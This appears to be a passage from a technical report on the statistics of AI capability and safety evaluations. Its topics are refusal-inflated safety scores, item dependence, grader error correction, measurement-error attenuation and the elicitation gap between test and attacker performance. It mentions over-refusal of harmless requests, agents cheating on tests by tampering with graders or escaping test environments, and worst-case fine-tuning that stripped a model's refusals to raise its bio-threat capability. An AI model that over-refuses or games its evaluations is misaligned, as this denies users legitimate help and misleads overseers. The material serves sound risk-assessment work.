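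A single number summarizes results on safety benchmarks much less well. These tests mostly measure how a model tends to respond, so a high "ability" may only mean that it refuses often. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated an ability for each of 134 models on each of eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two or three. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests that look dangerous. A developer can therefore raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind.

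Even the results from HarmBench alone seem to require more than one dimension. Stewart and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the results of 81 AI models and compared them by log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to the answers that occurred. The best one-dimensional version scored 0.322. Separating direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text reduced this to 0.258. Much of the difference came from the copyright items, where results probably depend on what an AI model has memorised as well as on its willingness to refuse, but some improvement remained after the researchers removed those items.

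### Answers that are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of separate answers is valid only under local independence, which means that once θ is known, success on one item gives no further information about success on another. Most AI models keep no memory from one item to the next, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee local independence. Two items may involve the same trick or the same unusual software, and a model that can use it will tend to solve both.

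Ignoring dependence between exercises makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the three-exercise example, solving the easy and medium exercises but not the hard one is 1.8 times as probable at θ = 1 as at θ = 0. Suppose the test also included a copy of the medium exercise with only the names changed, and the model solved that too. An analyst who treated the copy as independent would calculate a ratio of 3.1 from the same evidence.

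The severity of the problem seems to vary in practice. Hardy and colleagues found dependence between leaderboard items that persisted under every structure they tried. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate one-dimensional model to each of five benchmarks, using more than 3,000 AI models, and found acceptable or good overall fit on all five. Good overall fit doesn't rule out some clusters of related items, and a benchmark with 40 tasks has few other items to dilute their effect.

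The test-takers aren't independent either, because many of the models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals. Thousands of entries may therefore contain far fewer independent observations. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that running one model repeatedly reduces the noise in its own results but doesn't add test-takers for calibrating the items.

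### Items that favour particular models

The two-parameter formula also implies that a model with higher θ has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, tested this on 1,348 models and 5,761 reasoning questions. Their latent space item response model (LSIRM) places AI models and items on a map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows:

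logit P(correct) = θ + β − distance,

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and β is the easiness of the item. Two AI models can then have the same θ and do well on different questions.

One pair of models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, yet on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong. This was partly because some models preferred certain answers. On one set of 250 yes-or-no questions, a model got all 122 questions whose answer was "Yes" right and all 128 whose answer was "No" wrong. Another did the reverse. Their scores of 49% and 51% are what one would expect from models that always give the same answer, though they could be mistaken for equal, mediocre ability. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such preferences from the scores, one model in the first pair fell from 396th to 814th place and the other rose from 344th to 97th.

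The new ranking isn't necessarily right. In a separate experiment, a similar correction made rankings agree less with those from another scoring method. Hacking exercises that require a working solution are also less affected by this problem than multiple-choice questions. But the distance term still improved predictions of withheld answers after accounting for answer preferences, so item difficulty does seem to differ between some models.

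Items can also seem to behave differently between groups because the model of ability has too few dimensions. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and found 13 HarmBench items on which the two groups still differed. When they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request, the groups differed on only one item. There may still be real differences between the developers, since matching on the narrower ability estimates could have hidden them, and the comparison included only 32 models.

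### Deciding what capability means

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that evaluators make assumptions about how test answers reflect ability, whether or not they state them. Reporting plain accuracy treats every question as an equally good measure of the same thing. Item response theory instead models answers as depending on a latent ability, and other theories model them as depending on several separate skills. In one skill-based theory, a model solves a task only if it has every skill the task requires, apart from slips and lucky guesses. In another, any one of the relevant skills is enough. A failed task might mean that only one skill is missing under the first theory, but it counts against all of them under the second.

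Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card stating what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether other theories lead to the same conclusions. They do not claim that one theory is always best. They also discuss the objection that a benchmark only needs to predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret what it measures. This objection has some force for risk modelling, because if a score reliably predicted criminals' success, an analyst could use it without a theory of hacking ability. But for most harms, nobody has the records of attacks needed to establish such a prediction, so in practice analysts have to rely more on theory.

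FUSE, a framework by Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) for testing dangerous capabilities, measures hazardous knowledge, resistance to pressure and harm separately. The researchers tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics. They estimated knowledge with item response theory and used a scoring guide to rate how well each model resisted sustained pressure to comply. They measured harm by the share of requests that ended without compliant content and by how useful the content was when a model did comply. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in resistance, and when models that resisted well did comply, their content was no less usable.

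Jin and colleagues argue that a sum of these results would be meaningless, because one is on a logit scale, others are points on a scoring guide and another is a proportion. Correlations between knowledge, resistance and usefulness were between 0.33 and 0.56. With only 12 models, even the highest of these is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.85, so the main reason to keep the results separate is that they mean different things. A risk model can still use all of them, because it can represent how they interact, which a sum can't. If an AI model complied with 5% of requests, independently each time, someone who asked 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. The effect of refusals on harm therefore depends on the number of attempts, and how much each success matters depends on what the AI model knows.

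### A scale without a fixed zero or unit

The numbers on the ability scale are partly conventional. Takayama and Shimizu give the general rule that adding a constant to every ability and difficulty changes no probability, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant while dividing every discrimination by it. Multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 100 and adding 500, with the discriminations divided to match, would turn the estimate of 1.1 in the three-exercise example into 610. Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, the common-sense test, and fixed the unit by giving that benchmark a slope of 1. A capability of 0 on their scale therefore equals WinoGrande's difficulty rather than indicating no capability, and a capability of 2 is not twice a capability of 1.

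An arbitrary ability scale would be usable if something linked it to the harm parameter. Fitting an item response model does not provide that link, because the data contain only answers to test items. Suppose one analyst believes that the ransomware group has a 60% chance of getting into a network whatever the AI's ability, and another believes that the chance rises from 60% at θ = 0 to 80% at θ = 2. Both can use the same table of exercises, and at any given θ they would assign the same probability to every pattern of answers. More exercises or more AI models would make the estimates of θ more precise but would not favour either view.

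## Measurement error and the weakening of inferred harm

If researchers had a test score and a criminal group's success rate for each of many AI models, they could fit a line relating the two and use it to estimate p for the next model. But scores are noisy measurements of ability, and random noise makes the fitted line too flat, so harm seems to depend less on ability than it does. Other errors push scores in one direction and distort the line in other ways.

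### Few tasks and repeated runs

A model that solved 24 of 40 exercises would probably get a different score on 40 other exercises of the same kind. If the exercises are independent, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 8 percentage points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%. This error matters for estimating harm because a criminal group will face problems other than these 40.

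A model's answers also vary between runs, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running each exercise ten times reduces this variation but adds no new exercises. A tester who treated the 400 answers as independent would report a standard error of 2.4 points. If the model solved the same exercises every time, the correct figure would still be 8 points, more than three times as large. According to *evalci*, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) showed that the difference can be that large in practice.

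Related exercises have a similar effect. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran five AI agents once each on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with and without web access. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without the web and 21 with it. Much of the difference came from a set of linked problems, where an early sign error in the web run spread to later answers. If the 40 hacking exercises came in ten groups of four, and the model always solved either all or none of a group, the test would give only as much information as ten independent exercises. The standard error would double to about 15 points, and the Bayes factor in the ransomware example would fall from 2.2 to 1.2.

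### Wrong answer keys, contamination and cheating

Unlike chance variation, which raises a score as often as it lowers it, a wrong answer key nearly always lowers the score, because the marker rejects correct solutions. Chandra and colleagues at first counted several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as wrong. They then consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, and the physicists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Astra had been right each time, and its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

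Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models the most. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 20% of the tasks loses two percentage points, while a model that can solve all of them loses ten. In the ransomware example, the same error rate lowers the solve rates of 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.54. A score of 24 out of 40 is then stronger evidence for the higher rate, with a Bayes factor of 4.6 instead of 2.2. An analyst who didn't know about the wrong keys would underestimate the risk.

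Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six physics benchmarks for such errors. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed only four of the 152 apparent failures they examined to the model. They attributed the rest to flawed questions, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of a large expert-written exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the review.

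The size of that rise is hard to interpret because the first score covers 202 questions and the second covers only the 116 that remained. On four of the six benchmarks, including these, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed wrong answers that a faulty key or lenient grader had accepted. Marking errors are probably less common in hacking exercises where a program checks for a secret string than in physics derivations, and they may be more common in long written answers about biology.

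Contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into a model's training data, raises scores. So does cheating, such as when an agent looks up the answer or tampers with the marking program. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems and searched the records of the offline runs for escapes from the test environment, but found none. They still could not rule out leaks, because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The elicitation gap biases scores downward. All of these errors are one-sided, so adding more tasks with the same flaw does not remove them.

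### Correcting for an imperfect grader

A grader may be a person, a program or another AI model. The program that marks PHYBench, one of the six physics benchmarks, gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) when the key had √6P/18, although the two are equal. For a grader, sensitivity is the probability of accepting a correct answer, and specificity is the probability of rejecting a wrong one. If π is the true share of correct answers, the grader accepts

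observed share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

π = (observed share + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With an observed share of 0.60, a grader sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected share is 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.85, which raises it from about 8 percentage points to 9, even if the tester knows the grader's accuracy exactly.

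The tester usually has to estimate that accuracy by comparing the grader's judgements with human ones, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to estimate how accurately an AI model judged whether items from two reviews were similar, and found a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. It then repeated the correction 10,000 times with resampled data so that the final interval included the uncertainty in both estimates.

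The correction can give impossible results when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also fails if the grader detects nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which an AI judge flagged no defects although human reviewers confirmed 23, and the formula gave an estimate of zero or less.

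A grader that is less accurate on one model's answers than on another's can rank the two models in the wrong order. Suppose that model A solves 70% of the tasks and model B solves 66%, and that the grader's specificity is 0.95 for both. If its sensitivity is 0.84 on A's answers and 0.90 on B's, perhaps because A writes its answers in an unusual form, A scores 60.3% and B scores 61.1%. Adding more tasks would make this wrong order look more certain. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a Spotify study, applies the same algebra to changes in AI products. To correct the comparison, the tester needs human judgements of answers from both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one estimate of accuracy assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both.

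Something like this may have happened on PHYBench, where most of the errors the physicists found were the grader's. GPT-5.6-Sol came last of three models with 26.5% before the corrections and first with 90.2% after. The new order is weak evidence that it is the best model. The corrected scores were all within three points of each other, and the physicists chose which questions to check by looking at GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, so removing the flawed questions favoured that model.

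### Why noise flattens the slope

For the regression of harm on score, let θ be the share of exercises that a model would solve if testers had an unlimited supply of similar ones and marked them perfectly. Classical error means that the score scatters around this true value:

y = θ + e, where e is independent of θ.

The luck of which 40 exercises a test includes is roughly of this kind. Berkson error is the reverse, with the true value scattering around the recorded one:

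θ = y + e, where e is independent of y.

Berkson error could arise if an analyst gave every modified copy of a model the original's score, while the copies' abilities varied around it. When harm rises linearly with ability, Berkson error, unlike classical error, does not bias the slope, but it does make predictions less certain.

To see why, suppose that p = α + βθ + u, where u covers everything else that affects the group's success and is unrelated to θ and e. A least-squares fit of p on the score has the slope

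Cov(y, p)/Var(y) = β × Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + Var(e)).

Noise increases the variance of the scores, which is the denominator of the estimated slope, but not their covariance with p. This flattens the slope, an effect called attenuation, by multiplying β by the reliability ratio, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences between models.

For a 40-exercise test, the error variance is about 0.08², or 0.006. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points, the true variance is 0.009 and the reliability ratio is 0.009/0.015 = 0.6. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, so that a true score ten points higher goes with a five-point rise in p. The fitted slope will be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, a rise of only three points. Data on more models would make the estimate of 0.3 more precise without bringing it closer to 0.5. Random errors in p add scatter but do not flatten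 the line.

Measurement error does not always weaken a relationship. Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, explain that the bias can be in either direction when there are several noisy predictors, or when the error depends on the true value or on the outcome. The error could depend on the outcome if testers worked harder to get high scores from models they already suspected of being dangerous. Even classical error can bias an estimate upwards, as the simulations of curved dose-response relationships in *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* show.

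### Which slope to use for a new model

For predicting p from a new score, the flattened slope of 0.3 is often the right one to use, even though the true slope is 0.5. Suppose that the models in the data have an average score of 50% and an average p of 0.60, and that a new model of the same kind scores 70% on the same test. High scorers are luckier than average, so the best estimate of its true score is only 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 62%. Applying the true slope to that 12-point difference gives p = 0.66, as does applying the flattened slope to the full 20 points. Applying the true slope to the full 20 points gives 0.70, which is too high because it counts the model's luck as ability.

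The fitted slope becomes wrong when the test or the mix of models changes. In each row of the table, the new model scores 70% and the true slope is still 0.5.

| Situation | Reliability ratio | Right slope for prediction | Predicted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, same mix of models | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Test has 400 exercises instead of 40 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| True scores vary half as much | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
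| Average true score has risen to 70% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The last row may matter most in a field where models improve quickly. The slope is unchanged, but a score of 70% is now average, so it no longer suggests good luck. An analyst who kept the old line would still predict 0.66, because that line shrinks the score towards an outdated average.

Jiang and Ma (2024), in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models*, point out that predicting an outcome from a noisy measurement requires knowing the distribution of true values, as well as how the outcome depends on the true value and how noisy the measurement is. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated clinical prediction models whose users measured a predictor more or less precisely than the developers had. The predicted risks could become so badly calibrated that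 the model was no longer clinically useful.

The true slope is the right one for estimating the effect of a change in ability itself. If the relationship is causal and a developer removes dangerous knowledge from a model, lowering its true score by 20 points, p falls by 10 points. The fitted slope would give a fall of only 6 points.

### Three ways to correct the slope

Regression calibration replaces each score with the expected true score, as in the step from 70% to 62% above, and then fits the line again. With a single predictor, this equals dividing the fitted slope by the reliability ratio, which here gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The analyst must know the error variance and assume that the error is unrelated to p once θ is known.

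Analysts can estimate the error variance from repeated measurements if the errors are independent each time. Keogh and White note that repeated measurements cannot reveal a constant shift or an error that recurs in every repetition. Running the same 40 exercises again measures the variation between runs, but any errors in the answer key, any leaked answers and the chance effects of which exercises were chosen stay the same. An analyst who relied on these reruns would overestimate the scores' reliability and correct too little for measurement error. Using two separate sets of exercises would also capture the variation from the choice of exercises, but not contamination that affects both sets.

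Simulation-extrapolation also requires the error variance. The analyst adds artificial noise to the scores, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance, and refits the slope many times at each level. In the example, the average slope falls from 0.30 to 0.25, 0.21, 0.19 and 0.17. The analyst then fits a curve through these values and extends it back to zero error. The result depends on the type of curve. A quadratic gives about 0.42, which is closer to the true slope of 0.5 but still too low.

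*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) found a similar shortfall. In simulations with the correct error variance, the median bias was −19% for simulation-extrapolation and 0.8% for regression calibration. The paper also applied both methods to data on blood pressure and kidney function in pregnant women, where a single blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6. Regression calibration raised the slope from 1.18 to 2.04, and simulation-extrapolation raised it to 1.67. Regression calibration also widened the 95% interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23, because a correction can remove bias without recovering the information lost to noise.

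A full Bayesian error model jointly describes how scores arise from θ, how θ varies across models, and how p depends on θ. It can use the count of 24 out of 40 directly, give each model its own error variance, and allow for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. It also requires the most assumptions, because the analyst must choose a distribution for each part and priors for the unknown quantities, and may be unable to check those choices against the data. In a simple case that Jiang and Ma describe, with normal distributions throughout, the data cannot determine the slope if the variances of the measurement error and the scatter in the outcome are both unknown. A fitted slope of 0.3 could then result from a true slope of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6, or from a true slope of 0.3 and a perfect test, and the choice between them would depend on the prior.

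### Estimated ability in a price index

An analyst may use an ability estimated from many benchmarks instead of a single score, which makes the error harder to describe. *Measurement error in two-stage analyses, with application to air pollution epidemiology* (2012) explains that when one statistical model's predictions become the input to another, the errors differ in size between subjects and are correlated, so they fit neither the classical nor the Berkson pattern exactly.

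Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, had to deal with this problem when estimating how fast the price of AI fell between January 2025 and July 2026 for a given level of capability. Zhu estimated the capabilities of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, and then fitted prices to capability and month. The standard errors of the capability estimates ranged from 0.033 to 3.337, with a median of 0.135. Zhu handled them in three ways:

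- Treating the estimates as exact gave a price fall of 59% a year.
- Regression calibration gave 53%. It pulled each estimate towards the average for models that entered the market in the same month, and pulled the least certain ones furthest. An estimate with the median error kept 94% of its distance from that average, and the least certain one would keep about 2%.
- Drawing random values of capability from the range consistent with each model's scores gave 40%.

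The third method flattens the slope, although it looks like a careful way to carry uncertainty forward. Zhu drew the values without using the prices, so the draws added noise unrelated to price, and the estimated effect of capability on price was 0.61 times the estimate from the first method. A risk analyst who drew values of θ from test scores alone and then fitted p to them would make the same error. Such draws cause no problem when the analyst already knows how p depends on θ and only needs to carry the uncertainty about θ into the estimate of p.

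Zhu also tested nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Six worked differently for models released in different years, which could indicate contamination, though models from different years also differ in other ways. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but reduced the estimated price decline to between 29% and 32% a year under all three methods. Checking the rankings would not have revealed the problem, because the estimate depends on the distances between models. An estimate of p that depends on θ has the same weakness.

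## How far evaluations understate what a model can do

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work that testers do to get good results out of it. Testers choose the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and whether to train the model further, and an attacker may choose better. The elicitation gap δ is the difference between the ability that a user can get out of the model and θ, the ability it showed in the test. This gap varies between users. A state agency that holds a copy of the model and can spend a million dollars on training it will usually have a larger δ than a criminal group that pays for ordinary access. An analyst therefore has to state the user's budget, skill and access before estimating δ, as well as the date, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

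The ability available to the user is θ + δ. If the user can at least copy what the testers did, δ is zero or more. A less skilled user may get less than θ, and the analyst can allow for that shortfall when relating ability to the attacker's chance of success, p.

### Why more test questions do not help

The attacker's better methods played no part in the test, so the probability of the score depends only on θ:

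P(y | θ, δ) = P(y | θ).

Once θ is known, the score therefore provides no further information about δ, so the analyst's belief about δ must come from another source. Suppose this belief has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the ability scale, whatever the value of θ. If a model solves 60% of 40 equally hard exercises, the standard error of θ is about 0.32 and the standard deviation of θ + δ is about 0.60. Increasing the number of exercises to 4,000 reduces the standard error to 0.03, but the standard deviation of θ + δ only to 0.50. An analyst who ignored δ would also underestimate the available ability by 0.4 on average, however long the test.

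An error of that size can matter a great deal. In the ransomware example, a model of no use to the criminal group solves half of the exercises, and one that raises p to 0.8 solves 60%. If the group would get those rates but the testers get 0.4 less on the ability scale, the testers would see rates of about 40% and 50%. The Bayes factor for a score of 24 out of 40 would then rise from 2.2 to about 11, and the probability that the model helps a lot would rise from 49% to 83%.

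An analyst who considers a gap δ of zero and a gap of 0.4 equally likely gets a Bayes factor of only 3.0, because 24 successes would be surprisingly many if the testers had failed to draw out the model's full ability. That inference relies on the analyst's prior assumptions about what such models can do. Direct evidence about δ must come from studies that improve how a single model is used and measure the difference.

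### Gains measured in training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training and converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with the technique, and matching that score without it would take compute C′, the gain is C′/C. For example, a better way of selecting among a model's solutions to maths problems raised its score by 8 percentage points. A model trained with about 200 times as much compute scored 20 points higher than the original model did without the technique. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the technique's compute-equivalent gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

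Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20:

- Among prompting techniques, asking models to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks.
- Among scaffolds, an agent that searched through possible actions gained more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the running cost.
- Having a second model choose the best of 100 attempts gained more than 26 on a maths test.
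- Generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs gained more than 100 on programming problems.

Any further training that the techniques needed typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

A gain can also be large because extra training compute does little to raise scores on the benchmark. One combination of techniques had an estimated gain of 1.2 million on a hard maths test and only 6 on an easier one, and Davidson and colleagues regard some of the highest estimates as implausible. They also suspect that combined techniques gain less than the product of their separate gains. Converting any of these figures into δ requires knowing how much ability on the relevant tasks rises with compute. Developers now routinely use several of the techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, when training and running models, so adding their gains to a current score would count them twice.

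### METR's attempt to improve GPT-4

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured gains directly on 195 tasks for AI agents, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using a web browser. An agent that combined a simple scaffold with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions succeeded on 5% of the tasks. With OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 in the same scaffold, the agent succeeded on 30%. This improvement was comparable to the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

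METR then tried to raise the score further by adding tools, improving the instructions, and training another model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Treating the two scores as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the gain of about zero to 16 percentage points. If all tasks were equally hard, OpenAI's training would have added 2.1 on the ability scale and METR's work about 0.4.

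These figures suggest that the first competent round of training improves results far more than later adjustments do, but METR lists reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. It chose some tasks because a similar agent could sometimes solve them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents, and it spent only a day or two improving the raw model's results. On the other hand, it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, and few of the tasks involved dangerous skills, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. METR also tried two open-source agent programs, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple scaffold with the same model, so an attacker using either one would have had a negative δ.

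### One model in different software

Much larger differences have appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player isn't told the rules or goals. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The test's organiser, ARC Prize, runs all models in a standard setup to compare them on equal terms.

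In July 2026, OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of a long history. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the setup kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the leaderboard. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), says the overall score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

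Even 38.3% was far below what the model could score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) got 95.4% from GPT-5.6 Sol with a scaffold called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They got part of that gain by rerunning low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and keeping the better result.

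ARC Prize now also reports results from an adapted setup that preserves a model's reasoning between moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives that model's results under both setups, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) does the same for two later models.

| Model | Standard setup | Other setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's two settings | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 |
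| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Schema | 13.3% | 95.4% | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |

No fixed correction to the standard score would work for all of these models. The adapted setup also changes their ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest on the standard setup, at 81.2%, but GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon score well above that on the adapted setup.

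The gains from different improvements can't just be added together. In the standard setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, the same change added only 0.2 points because the score was already 98.4%. These are launch-day figures, and ARC Prize later revised five metrics, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

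Constantin's title raises a reasonable objection, that the extra points belong to the software and not to the model. That distinction matters for comparing models, but less for estimating harm, since an attacker uses both together. An attacker may not even need much skill, since OpenAI got its gain from two settings it offers to customers. Puzzle games are very different from hacking, and the table does not give the size of δ for a cyber test. But it does show that a detail in the setup can make a professionally run test miss most of what a model can do.

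### Training a model for the worst case

Evaluators can also try to measure θ + δ directly by playing the attacker themselves. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes evaluators in this role as a bounding adversary, meaning one at least as dangerous as the real attacker. If the evaluators fail, the real attacker should fail too, unless better methods appear later.

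In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used the company's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in biology and in hacking. They did this before OpenAI released the model, which anyone can now download and modify. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, relevant training data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

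The extra training had a large effect on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on one set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, but after the extra training it exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement came from ending refusals and from better use of a web browser. The trained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Having several copies of the model vote on the answer did not help on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting.

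The researchers barely improved gpt-oss's hacking skills. They trained it on 264 exercises, but its gain on separate professional-level exercises was within the margin of error. Three other approaches, including generating several attempts and choosing among them, added no more than four points. The model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and web browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. On simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints, so the test without hints could not detect a small improvement.

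Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. δ should therefore include the gain from repetition only for users who can tolerate that many failures.

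According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach its "High" level of capability in either field. This is better evidence than a test of the released model, because it specifies the attacker it assumes. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and might have missed some of the model's ability. The small gain in hacking was also measured on a 2025 model with weak general agent skills. Current models are much better agents, and the same training could produce a larger or smaller gain in them.

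### A distribution for the gap

The measured gains fall into two rough groups. Further work added between zero and about eight points when the model was already competently trained and the test setup suited it. Fixing refusals, a lack of basic training or the repeated loss of the model's own reasoning added 25 points or more. A probability distribution for δ should therefore have most of its weight near zero and a long right tail, and the weight in the tail should depend on what the testers did. Records of refusals, results at several effort levels and trials of more than one scaffold would help an analyst judge that weight.

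Published gains probably overstate the typical gain. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers who introduce a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it looks best. The ARC-AGI-3 cases attracted attention because the differences were large, while changes of settings that make no difference are rarely written up. A developer that wants to release a model has the opposite incentive, since a small gain from worst-case training supports the release. Neither kind of study is a random sample of gaps, so a simple average of their results would be a poor estimate of the typical gap.

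It's also unclear whether gaps shrink as models improve. METR's results fit the idea that developers make the easy improvements themselves, but Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often benefit more from new techniques. On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between adapted and standard scores for OpenAI's models fell from 36 points with GPT-6 Astra to 30 with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the adapted scores were already at or near 100%, so any rise in the standard score had to narrow it. Percentage points are a poor unit here because a δ of 1 on the ability scale raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 95% only to 98%, and from 1% only to 3%. A large gap can therefore look small on a test that is saturated or much too hard.

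### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating a measured capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the score reaches the level considered dangerous. They cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met if the model passed half of the tasks.

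With a distribution for δ, a developer can calculate such a margin. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when the attacker can get it to solve 60% of a set of equally hard exercises, and that δ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5. This is only an illustration, though its median of 0.35 is close to METR's gain. One gap in ten would be larger than 1.15. To cover the other nine, the developer would have to act when the test score reached 32%. If there were also a 10% chance that a fault in the setup had caused a gap of 2 or more, the developer would have to act at 17% or lower to get the same level of protection. The size of the margin depends mostly on the tail of the distribution, where there is the least evidence, and a large margin restricts many models that are not dangerous. Checking the setup for faults may be less of a burden than restricting those models.

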